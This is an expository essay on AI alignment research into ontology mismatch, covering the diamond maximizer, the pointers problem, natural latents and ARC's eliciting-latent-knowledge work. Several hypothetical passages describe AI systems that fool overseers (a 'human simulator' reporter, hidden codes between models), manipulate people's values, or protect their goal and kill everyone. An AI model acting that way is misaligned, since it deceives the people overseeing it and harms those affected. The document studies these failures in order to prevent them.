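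An example by Bill Hibbard, which he designed for another purpose, shows how little has to change. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, wanted agents that would not deceive themselves by tampering with their own observations. He proposed that the agent should first learn a model, and that its utility function should contain a description to match against that model. In his example, the environment has three true-or-false variables:

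sₜ = rₜ₋₁ xor vₜ₋₁ with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

rₜ = sₜ₋₁

vₜ = rₜ₋₁

Here "xor" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The agent can see s and v but not r, and it gets a utility of 1 whenever its action matches r. The programmers do not know what name r will have in the learned model, so they describe it as the variable the agent does not observe. Hibbard argues that the agent will almost certainly learn the right network, in which only r fits the description.

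The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but Hibbard proves that it will not, because it would then estimate r less accurately. Each r copies the previous s, so an agent that keeps watching always knows r. If it blinds itself for one step, it has to calculate the next r from older observations and will be right only 99% of the time.

The same equations allow a shorter model. Since r is s one step earlier and v is s two steps earlier, a model that remembers past values of s needs only one rule:

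sₜ = sₜ₋₂ xor sₜ₋₃ with probability 0.99, and the opposite otherwise

This model makes identical predictions but has no unobserved variable, so nothing in it matches the programmers' description. The environment hasn't changed, and the agent has learned nothing new about it. Hibbard's example avoids this problem because its rules look back only one step. He accepts that a description may match no variable or several, in which case the agent may fail or have to keep learning. He expects human designers to know enough about the physical world to write better descriptions, and leaves the matching to research on recognising people and objects.

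### Objections to the thought experiment

A commenter on the Arbital article blamed much of the difficulty on the choice of diamond as the example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which the commenter thought would fail even for diamond. An AI that had learned from experience what a word refers to could use the same learning process again after its model of physics changed. This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic, whose programmers wrote the definition by hand. But it assumes that the learning process would settle on what people meant, which is the issue Yudkowsky raised with his question about the causes of pictures. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real problem, but objected to this way of approaching it.

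Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), thought that researchers had started in the wrong place by speculating about AIXI. Some people care about diamonds, so some process produces minds that do, and Turner wanted to study that process first. One reader replied that nobody values diamonds for their chemistry. There is some support for this, since many buyers pay more for a mined diamond than for a synthetic one with the same structure. The human example shows that a mind can come to value things in the world, but it may not show that a mind can value the quantity Yudkowsky defined.

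### Turner's proposal

In 2022 Turner described how ordinary training methods might produce an AI that makes a lot of diamond. The proposal uses shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Turner. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) defines shards as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" that form when a reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. For example, someone who feels rewarded by a friend's smile becomes more inclined to spend time with friends.

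Training would begin with a large model that learns to predict images, text and other data, and so acquires a concept of diamond before it has any goal. The model would then learn to control a robot by imitating people. Next, the trainers would reward it for approaching diamonds and penalise it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that are not diamonds. Turner expects that the easiest adjustment would connect the existing concept to the robot's movements, creating a diamond shard. The AI would then move on to harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, each with a diamond at the end. The trainers would also reward it for preferring a 50% chance of five diamonds to a certain two, to teach it to value larger expected amounts.

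Eventually the AI would understand its own training. If it still cared mainly about diamonds, it would foresee that losing this value would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would act to protect the value. Nobody would have to define "diamond", because the AI would seek whatever resembled the typical examples in its own model. The story ends with the AI killing everyone and making diamonds. Turner allows this ending because the exercise tests only whether an AI can acquire a chosen goal.

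The trainers can rule out only the alternatives they think to test. Pursuing any concept that matches "diamond" in every training scene earns the same reward, just as both pairings in the sealed-box example fitted the data equally well. Turner assumes that the model's existing concept is the easiest one for training to use. That is plausible for diamonds and sapphires, but the scenes would contain no evidence about carbon-14.

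A defender of the original problem also objected that a robot trained only around diamonds would not become very intelligent, and that the tasks needed to make it intelligent would give it other goals. The defender added that the robot might come to value glitter, or being near diamonds, and that nobody could predict which of these values would survive once it began to resolve conflicts between them. Turner agreed that forming the right shard was a likely point of failure, but thought that fairly simple changes to the training might be enough. Turner also saw no reason why other values had to replace the diamond one when they could exist beside it.

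Yudkowsky and Turner were also trying to solve different problems. Yudkowsky's problem is to design an agent that is certain to maximise one simple thing, so that researchers can learn how to aim any agent at any target. Turner considers a pure maximiser unnatural and very hard to build, and would accept an AI that makes many diamonds among other things. Building such an AI would therefore not solve Yudkowsky's problem, though it might matter more in practice.

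The proposal is a detailed story without experimental support, and it depends on predicting what an AI will value from how people train it. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, says that a theory that could make such predictions would be an important advance. For simplicity, the paper assumes that the agent's world model never changes, which it acknowledges is somewhat unrealistic.

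Turner's open questions include a change of ontology. An AI might believe it is a robot and then learn that it is running on many computers in a server farm. If it had learned to value being near diamonds, it would have to decide what "near" now meant.

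## Values over unobserved variables, and which variables can be translated

The programmers of the diamond maximizer had an exact definition of what they wanted, but someone who wants a friend to be happy has no such definition and cannot observe happiness directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth (2020) asks what an AI should aim for when it tries to help such a person.

### What the person's utility depends on

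Wentworth models the person as an agent that maximises expected utility. Its world model M is a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and it chooses the action a with the highest value of

EU(a) = E[u(X) | do(a), M]

X stands for all the variables in the model, and do(a) means that the agent makes a happen rather than learning that it happened. The agent has to use M to compute the expectation because u is a function of M's variables. Most of these variables are latent. For example, people sense light and vibrations, but they care about trees, cars and other people, which they have to infer.

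People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone who wants a friend to be happy wants more than a convincing act. But people may never learn the true value. Wentworth imagines paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque aboard a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If the engraver omits your name, you have not got what you wanted, even though you may never find out.

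A person can also value variables they never think about, such as the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, because making a choice doesn't require calculating total utility. Suppose utility is a sum, f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + f₃(X₃) + …, with one term for each person in the world. If a decision affects only X₃, the person can compare f₃(X₃) under each option and ignore the other terms. Wentworth compares this to "lazy" evaluation in programming, where a short program defines an infinite list but computes an entry only when another part of the program uses it. An AI that watches the person's choices cannot learn how much they value the stranger's happiness, because no choice ever depends on it.

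Finally, a latent variable may correspond to nothing at all. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts.

### The hidden genocide

An AI that does not yet know what a person values might show them pictures from several possible worlds and ask them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little news coverage. Suppose one picture in a thousand from that world shows a mass grave. A person who looks at twenty of these pictures will see no graves 98% of the time, and will rank that world about as high as a peaceful one. When they do see a grave, probably in a picture of a news broadcast, they rank the world low. The AI may then conclude that people dislike news about mass killings, and steer towards worlds where the killings are not reported.

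The AI has optimised the person's estimate of their utility when it should have optimised the utility itself. It could instead describe its possible actions and let the person rank them. But the person would then have to predict each action's consequences, which takes an accurate model and a lot of thought. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

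The AI must therefore choose between the person's model, in which the utility function is well defined but the predictions are poor, and its own better model, which may lack the variables the utility function needs. The heating controller faced the same choice between its classical and quantum models. In her review of Wentworth's essay, Vanessa Kosoy called the question important but not very new, because de Blanc had already asked it about a single agent.

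In his version of the problem, Wentworth asks what it means for the latent variables in a person's model to correspond to something in the world or in another model, and which functions of which variables they correspond to. He calls the latent variables pointers because, to the person, they feel like real things in the world. In 2020 he considered this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment. ARC's work on training a reporter to translate an AI's model addresses a closely related question.

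### Ghosts and depression

Abram Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates several difficulties that readers of the essay had run together. The genocide example is partly about what he calls amplified values. People cannot examine a whole world, so somebody has to specify what it would mean for them to judge one better than they can now. Another difficulty is how to give an AI a small amount of information, such as a training signal, that will lead it to learn human values. That information may also fit many utility functions equally well. Demski cites Armstrong's result that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this, because a simple explanation can get a person's values exactly backwards. An AI that is still unsure what people value may also have an incentive to manipulate them into adopting values that are easier to satisfy.

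All of these difficulties could arise even if the person and the AI shared an ontology, but Demski thinks Wentworth was mainly writing about what happens when they don't.

Ghosts are a confusing example of this because, if there are no ghosts, none are unhappy and the AI has nothing to do for them. Demski therefore imagines a person whose whole morality rests on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors, including their reasons for being honest and for not murdering relatives. Even then, the person's beliefs may already determine what they would value if they learned that ghosts did not exist, and the AI could infer that. The hard case is a person who would not trust their own reaction. They might keep the old rules without the ghosts, or give up everything that the ghosts had justified and keep simple pleasures such as dancing, or try to work out which rules they would have adopted anyway.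 Demski thinks that this person needs philosophical help to decide.

One commenter doubted that such cases matter much, since most of a person's values do not depend on ghosts, and someone who stops believing in them will still protect their family. That seems right about ghosts, but Demski's other example is harder to dismiss.

People talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes low mood, poor sleep and other symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose that people wanted to eliminate depression but could not understand the detailed model, and that an AI modelled every symptom and link without a variable for depression itself. The AI should not try to convince people that depression is gone, and it should not use their cruder model, because that would make its treatments worse.

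Demski proposes testing whether the person believes that the AI's estimate of depression tracks the true level. Matching the person's own estimate would not be enough, because the AI could achieve that by deceiving them. People already make such judgements about experts, and many would trust a distinguished psychiatrist to recognise depression better than they could. The test lets an AI use concepts that nobody else understands, but it depends on the person being good at judging whom to trust. A patient who is charmed into trusting an incompetent psychiatrist would wrongly accept that psychiatrist's estimates.

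### Whose beliefs the AI should use

In the discussion that followed Wentworth's essay, Demski argued that an AI should learn a person's prior (the probabilities they start with, before seeing the evidence) as well as their utility function. An AI that combined the person's utility function with its own beliefs could act in ways the person had good reason to reject. If it believed the moon was made of blue cheese, for example, it might make plans the person did not trust, even though it had their values exactly right.

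Demski also argued that an AI would lose nothing by using the person's prior, because if the person has reason to trust the AI's learned model, an AI that started from the person's prior would have the same reason and would adopt the model too. Kosoy asked how such an AI could outperform the person. She answered, as part of her own formal model, that it could have different sensors and more computing power.

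One objection is that human beliefs are full of errors. Demski replied that he meant the prior people would endorse on reflection, not the one an AI could extract from their behaviour or brains. People have long experience of valuing things that turn out not to exist, and the AI should learn how they think they ought to respond. In principle, this answers the case of the believer in ghosts, but the AI would still have to find out what people would endorse, and they may disagree.

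Demski doubted that anyone could, or needed to, find a general method for matching variables between models. Wentworth disagreed. He accepted that some concepts have no counterpart, but thought that a good method could report an error in those cases and find the right match in most others. This would improve on de Blanc's procedure, which always returns its best map, however bad the fit. Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the errors, so something like Demski's approach would still be useful in those cases.

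Another reader asked why an advanced AI would find any of this difficult, given that it would know what English words mean. Wentworth answered that even if the right variables exist somewhere in the AI, people still have to identify them, or at least build a training signal that depends on them. Suppose an AI wants a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button. The reader thought this was a problem of motivation, which would arise even with a perfect translation between the two models. The distinction is useful because the mathematical work that followed deals only with whether a translation exists.

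### Natural latents

Different people, and different neural networks, often seem to arrive at similar concepts, and Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee this. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, whose models give the same joint probabilities to two observed variables, X₁ and X₂. Each model also has a latent variable, Λᴬ in Alice's and Λᴮ in Bob's. Alice wants to be sure that Λᴬ is a function of Λᴮ, whatever Λᴮ turns out to be. If Alice is the person and Bob is the AI, that function translates the AI's concept into the person's.

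The answer depends on two properties. A latent variable Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. A latent variable is *redundant* if X₁ alone is enough to work it out and so is X₂ alone. There must be functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent has both properties. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of two well-separated portions of the gas, each containing a great many molecules. Either portion is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, so temperature is close to redundant. Once the temperature is known, learning the exact molecular motions in one portion gives almost no information about those in the other, so temperature also comes close to mediating.

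Neither property is enough alone. A complete list of the molecules in both portions mediates, but nobody could work it out from one portion. The number 7 is redundant, because anyone can produce it without looking at the gas, but it does not mediate.

### Why a mediator determines a redundant variable

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over them, then Λ′ must be a function of Λ. Intuitively, Λ carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, which includes Λ′.

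When both properties hold exactly, the proof is short. For any fixed value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both functions equal Λ′. If Λ′ has a particular value with probability p given that value of Λ, then the probability that both functions give that value of Λ′ is p, because they always agree, and also p², because they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Each value of Λ therefore allows only one value of Λ′.

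Real cases are approximate, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors as entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit. If Λ fails to mediate by at most ε₁ bits, and each observed variable leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε₁ + 2ε₂

where the left side is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when Λ is known.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. She flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias is Λ, the batches are X₁ and X₂, and the median of the first batch is Λ′. Given the bias, all the flips are independent, so ε₁ is zero. The first batch determines Λ′ exactly. The second batch nearly always has the same median, except when the coin is close to fair, so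 it leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about Λ′. The theorem implies that the bias determines Λ′ to within about 0.12 bits.

The bound is not tight. Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that 0.058 bits is enough here, and a direct calculation using a normal approximation for the number of heads gives an actual uncertainty of about 0.041 bits.

### When Alice can be sure

If Λᴬ is a natural latent, it is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent, Λᴮ, mediates between X₁ and X₂, as it should if his model fully explains how they are related. Alice then has her guarantee, because the central theorem makes Λᴬ a function of Λᴮ.

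They also prove that no weaker condition is enough. Suppose Λᴬ mediates and is a function of every mediating latent Bob could use. Bob could use X₁ itself, which mediates trivially because X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. So Λᴬ must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so Λᴬ must be a function of X₂ as well. Λᴬ is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is a natural latent.

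This half of the proof depends on the assumption that Λᴬ mediates. Without it, Alice could choose the number 7, which is a function of anything Bob might use but isn't a natural latent.

For the guarantee to hold, a person's concept only has to be redundant, but the AI's latent variables have to mediate. Suppose a person cares about the colour of a bicycle in a photograph. The colour is redundant because they could tell it from any small patch of the photograph. If the AI's latent variables mediate between the patches, meaning that they fully explain why the patches resemble one another, then the AI must have represented the colour somewhere, even if it has no separate variable for it.

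The theorem does not locate the colour within Bob's latent, which might be an enormous list of numbers with the colour spread across all of them. But Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to represent natural latents in a more convenient form. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediator can, so a system with limited memory has a reason to use it when predicting one thing from another. This argument is informal and is not part of the proof.

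### When predictions differ

An ontological crisis usually brings new predictions, but Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a scientific concept will survive in a later theory if it is a natural latent over things the old theory predicted correctly, and if the new theory explains how those things are related.

This fits the heating controller quite well. Its classical and quantum models make almost identical predictions about thermometer readings from two halves of a warm room, and temperature is close to a natural latent over those readings. Near absolute zero the predictions diverge, so the guarantee no longer applies. The two ways of repairing the controller's goal also led to different results there.

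But "almost identical" may not be enough. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describe a channel that carries a million-bit message. One agent is nearly certain that the output always copies the input, while the other is nearly certain that the channel is broken and the output is random. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵.

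For the first agent, the message is very nearly a natural latent over the input and the output. For the second, the input and output share almost no information, so an empty latent is natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions, the measure de Blanc used, is only about 50 bits. Two agents' concepts can therefore differ by a million bits when their predictions diverge by only 50, and longer messages can make the difference between their concepts arbitrarily large.

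Some readers did not see this as a defect. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a clever experiment can change how researchers think about the whole brain, so a small amount of evidence should be able to cause a large change of ontology. Fifty bits is also a lot of evidence, enough to overturn odds of 10¹⁵ to one. But if changes of ontology can look like the example, the theorem does not help with some of the changes that matter most.

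Wentworth and Lorell found a partial remedy. They can construct particular natural latents for the two agents that still differ by about a million bits but disagree by only about 100 bits in what they imply about the messages. They later proved a general bound of this kind, which weakens as the number of observed variables grows. In the discussion of their 2025 paper, they accepted that approximate agreement on predictions remains a problem for the main theorems, except for a version from *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) for agents that look for the shortest description of their data.

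### When no natural latent exists

Many related variables have no exact natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes or no, and they match 90% of the time. An exact natural latent would have to be something that either signal alone determines with certainty. Only a constant meets that condition, and a constant doesn't explain why the signals usually match. In general, an exact natural latent exists only when each observed variable determines the same underlying fact, and the variables are independent once that fact is known.

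Approximate natural latents are more common, but these two signals are not close to having one. Using a constant as the latent leaves the information they share, about 0.53 bits, unexplained. Using X₁ explains all of it, but X₂ leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about X₁.

Grouping observations can make a variable a better approximate natural latent. For example, a die's bias is a good approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls but not over two single rolls, because one roll gives little evidence about the bias and 500 give a lot. Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the data, and the theorem does not specify which division to choose.

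A more serious limit is that redundancy excludes many of the things that made the pointers problem hard. The engraved plaque leaves no trace on Earth, and a friend may hide their unhappiness well. One reader of the 2025 paper also observed that people often care about things that typical sensors do not come close to determining. The simplest case is the coin in the sealed box. No observation determines which way up it lies, so "heads" is not a natural latent. Alice at least gets a warning in these cases, which she would not get from de Blanc's score.

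The "observed" variables can be something other than sensor readings, such as the detailed states of molecules in the gas example. A defender of the approach could take X₁ and X₂ to be the states of two parts of the friend's brain, each of which might reveal the friend's mood. But Alice would then need a probability for every possible state of those parts, and her probabilities would have to match Bob's. Someone who merely wants a friend to be happy doesn't have such probabilities.

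### Extensions in 2026

Wentworth and Lorell had long worked with a weaker kind of natural latent, which they call stochastic. The data does not have to determine it, as long as each of Λ, X₁ and X₂ mediates between the other two. *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", appeared in August 2025 and noted that such triples are relatively easy to look for in a dataset. It also presented a proof that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, even approximately, a natural latent of the stricter kind exists too.

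Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found that a step in the proof was wrong. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, they reported numerical evidence that the result was still true, and guessed that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two. In *Redux* (August 2026), Lorell announced a proof after about a month of work with language models. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

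The theorem guarantees that the best strict natural latent has at most C times the total error of any stochastic one. Lorell's proof gave C = 1,771. Readers have since reduced this to 96, and one has extended the result, with different bounds, to any number of observed variables. With C = 96, if a stochastic natural latent has a total error of 0.001 bits, there is a strict one with a total error below 0.1 bits. The theorem fills a gap in the theory, although a reader who worked on the extension did not think it mattered much to the wider research programme.

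*A Summary of Condensation* (March 2026) connects natural latents to a more general theory by Sam Eisenstat. A natural latent is a single variable that affects all the observations, whereas Eisenstat allows many variables, each affecting some of them. To score a model on a group of observations, Eisenstat adds up the information in every latent variable that affects at least one of them and compares the total with the information in the observations themselves. In the best models, the total never exceeds the information in the observations, whichever group is chosen.

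The example has 36 points in four clusters, and the clusters form two larger groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones scores badly, because a description of the last few points has to include details of all the others. A model with variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that the clusters share scores much better.

If two models both have perfect scores, then each latent variable in one is a function of its counterpart in the other and the broader variables above that counterpart. The agreement between two natural latents is a special case. Eisenstat's theory is probably closer to how people think, since a concept like "dog" belongs under broader ones like "animal". But a perfect score still requires that each latent variable can be determined from any single observation it affects, so the theory doesn't cover hidden facts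 such as the engraving on the plaque. As Demski notes in *Condensation and Relevance*, both theories also assume that the agents already agree on a few given variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments.

### Concepts that people value

None of these results identifies the concepts a person cares about. A brick's temperature may well be a natural latent, but hardly anyone cares much about it. Someone would still have to find out which of the translatable concepts matter to the person, and how much.

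The opposite problem is that valued concepts may not be natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) argues that Wentworth and Lorell keep returning to a few examples, such as gases, dogs, biased coins and trees, and very rarely discuss friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes a standard list of concepts for testing the mathematics, but reports no results. The list begins with balls, oranges and a volume of gas, continues with dogs in general and one dog called Fido, and ends with monogamy and consciousness.

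One reader doubted that even "chair" could be translated, because stools, rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. That shared feature depends on how people use them, so an agent that never sits might have no reason to group them together.

Another reader proposed honesty. An ant trap deceives ants into carrying poison home, but few people would call its owner dishonest, probably because they don't think of themselves as communicating with ants. The reader worried that a superintelligent AI might see its dealings with humans in the same way. Others noted that people tend to call a false surrender under a white flag dishonest, but not an ambush in war. One of them suggested that the word "dishonest" already implies that the deception is bad. If so, an AI could correctly predict every ambush and false surrender without having a variable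 for the distinction people draw between them.

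## Learning to translate an AI's concepts, and concepts with no human counterpart

The theorems about natural latents give conditions under which a translation between two models exists, but they don't produce one. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, asked whether people could train a neural network to translate by grading its answers to questions about the world. They found that a network could get every answer marked correct without translating anything.

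### The vault and the two reporters

In one example, an AI operates the many mechanical devices in a vault that holds a diamond, and a camera films the room. The AI uses a trained model, the *predictor*, to predict what the camera will show next, given the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions. It carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate highest.

Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they can judge them only by the video. A sequence that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal looks as good as one that protects the diamond. But a predictor that forecasts the video correctly probably represents the swap somewhere in its calculations. ARC wants to extract that information with a *reporter*, an extra output stage that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

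The trainers can grade an answer only when they are sure of the truth, so they use scenes in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They hope the reporter will still answer correctly when a stronger AI does things they can't follow.

To see what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the person and the predictor reason with different networks of variables. The person has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor has a variable for what is at each point (x, y, z). Here the translation map φ is simple. The reporter goes through the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which of the person's categories that point falls under. A reporter that works this way is a *direct translator*.

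A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the predicted video, and gives that as its answer without using the coordinates.

| Scene | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft, visible on camera | No | "No" | "No" |
| Theft that leaves a perfect fake | No | "No" | "Yes" |

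Training scenes are all like the top two rows, so both reporters have the same training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If the people labelling the scenes ever make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake. De Blanc's method had a similar tie over the coin in the sealed box, which nothing in either model could break. Here, the predictor contains the information that separates the two reporters, but training doesn't reward using it.

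### Why better labels may not be enough

ARC tests a training method by looking for any case, however unlikely, in which it would fail. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on today's AI might fail with little warning soon after AI overtakes people. A counterexample shows only that a method isn't guaranteed to work, so the method might still work in practice. ARC counts an answer as a failure only if the question is straightforward, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model has the information to do better.

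One way to get better labels is to let a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then report what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while someone watching checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that simulates the person watching will give a wrong answer in training. But a reporter that checks for all hundred weaknesses will get every answer right in training and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

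AI assistants could teach people the missing physics, but the computing power required is an obstacle. Gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers little by little to reduce its errors, may find ways of predicting the world that science could reach only with far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second system might take much more computation to train.

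People might instead skip the science and adopt whatever network of variables predicts best. In the worst case, that network has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". A person using it could predict the video perfectly and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was safe.

Even if the rest of the plan succeeds, someone still has to work out what corresponds to "diamond" in an unfamiliar model. Christiano and colleagues called this ontology identification and devoted most of their report to it, although they were unsure whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. They thought a clean mismatch, such as one between solid objects and vibrating strings, was useful for examples but not very likely. They were far more worried about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal categories are neither more detailed nor more general than human ones, and people might not recognise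 them as categories at all.

### Penalising the human simulator

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, training could still favour the direct translator based on how it works. Trainers might penalise complexity, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a dictionary. This works when the predictor is small. But the dictionary grows with the predictor and the model of human reasoning does not, so the penalty will favour the human simulator once the predictor is large enough.

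Trainers could also penalise a reporter for relying on late stages of the predictor's calculations. The predictor works out the video last, and a human simulator seems to need the finished video, whereas a direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out where the diamond is.

In the counterexample, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it always shows a safe diamond, and will then steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor has not yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it has already established that nobody would notice. The penalty would reward a reporter for finishing early by answering "yes" once it establishes that either the diamond is safe or people will believe it is.

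The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then invited the public to submit proposals. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, although most submissions followed approaches it had already considered. Several proposals would reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, while a direct translator's answers change with the facts.

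A reporter can get this reward by using the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose someone who watches an uneventful video is 99% sure the diamond is safe, and 10 out of 1,000 uneventful-looking plans end in a theft hidden by a perfect fake. The direct translator answers "no" for those 10. The seeded reporter treats some digits of the predictor's state as a random number and uses it to answer "no" 1% of the time, which is also about 10 times. Its answers therefore vary just as much, but it has only a 1% chance of catching any particular theft. It also does well in training, because people are almost certain of the truth in those scenes and its random answers nearly always match theirs.

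A stronger version of the idea rewards the reporter when its answers help a second AI with a task such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. Random answers are less useful for that. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people cannot check. ARC considered ways to prevent this and found that a clever enough code might still work, though it called this an additional pessimistic assumption.

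Christiano and colleagues did not rule out a penalty on computing time as a remedy. It might favour the direct translator, which can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The penalty would need a set of training questions hard enough to make the human simulator slow, and they did not know whether such a set exists.

### Whether narrow data can settle a concept's edges

Some readers of the report asked what would follow if somebody solved the problem. They considered a method that starts with a set of easy cases, which people can label perfectly, and produces a reporter for one yes-or-no question. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the true answer is "no", and it must correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

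The trainers could apply such a method repeatedly. The first reporter's new "yes" answers are reliable, so the trainers can add them to the easy set, train a new predictor, and obtain a reporter that handles still more cases. Unless the trainers fail to find a suitable predictor, the process stops only after it has answered every case correctly. The readers did not prove that the process would reach that point, but they found no contradiction in supposing that it does.

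They did find the result hard to believe. People often have to decide how to extend a concept to unfamiliar cases, and their decision depends on what they want the concept for. For example, a robotic surgeon might turn a pet dog into its exact mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves because its mirrored biochemistry cannot use any food on Earth. A mirrored diamond is as good as before. To extend "healthy" and "in the vault" correctly to these cases, a reporter seems to need information about what people value in dogs and diamonds, and nobody put that information into the easy set.

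The main reply was that not every case needs a correct answer. If someone grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault, there may be no right answer, and the reporter can output "ambiguous". An AI that looks for plans where the answer is clearly "yes" can avoid such cases without anyone resolving them. The original argument also began with questions that have objective answers. When it is extended to cases where the question's meaning is in doubt, the assumption that a suitable predictor always exists becomes much harder to accept.

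The reply is convincing for the vault, where there are many undisputed ways to keep a diamond safe, but less convincing for the dog. An owner who has never heard of mirrored molecules would not see "Is the dog healthy?" as ambiguous, and even an autopsy would show normal organs. The reporter would have to recognise that this change requires attention to the owner's concept, while treating a dog that has turned round as an ordinary case. One commenter thought that some cases follow safely from the training examples under fairly weak assumptions, so the process could stop there, but nobody in the discussion specified those assumptions.

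### Turning activations into text

ARC's worst-case problem appears to remain open, but practical work on translating a network's internal states has advanced quickly and become less concerned with complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to solving specific safety problems directly. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but turning internal activity into text was proving tractable.

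The need to translate an AI's concepts has also grown. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a model's written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model as a pair. One copy receives an activation, the long list of numbers that represents the model's state at some point in a text, and describes it in words. The other tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone, and the training rewards accurate reconstruction. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet, and the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" before the model reached the end of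 the line, where the rhyme would go.

This closely resembles a proposal ARC considered in 2022. It rewards the describing model for using the activation, which training a reporter on human labels may not do. If the predictor in the vault example represented a theft and the description left it out, the reconstruction would probably be less accurate. But ARC's objection also applies, because the two copies learn together and the reward doesn't stop them from developing a code that human readers would misinterpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. They checked their case studies with independent methods, and found that the descriptions helped automated investigators examine a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. These results are good evidence that the descriptions often carry real information, but they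 don't rule out the failure ARC described, in which a translation is correct only where people can check it.

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) offers a more direct check. Researchers often treat a direction in the space of a model's activations as a candidate concept. Feng trained a language model to write passages that push the activations as far as possible along a chosen direction. Anyone can then run the passage through the original model and measure the effect. Feng tested the method on directions that another interpretability technique had identified and that were not used in training, and it found text that activated 89% of them.

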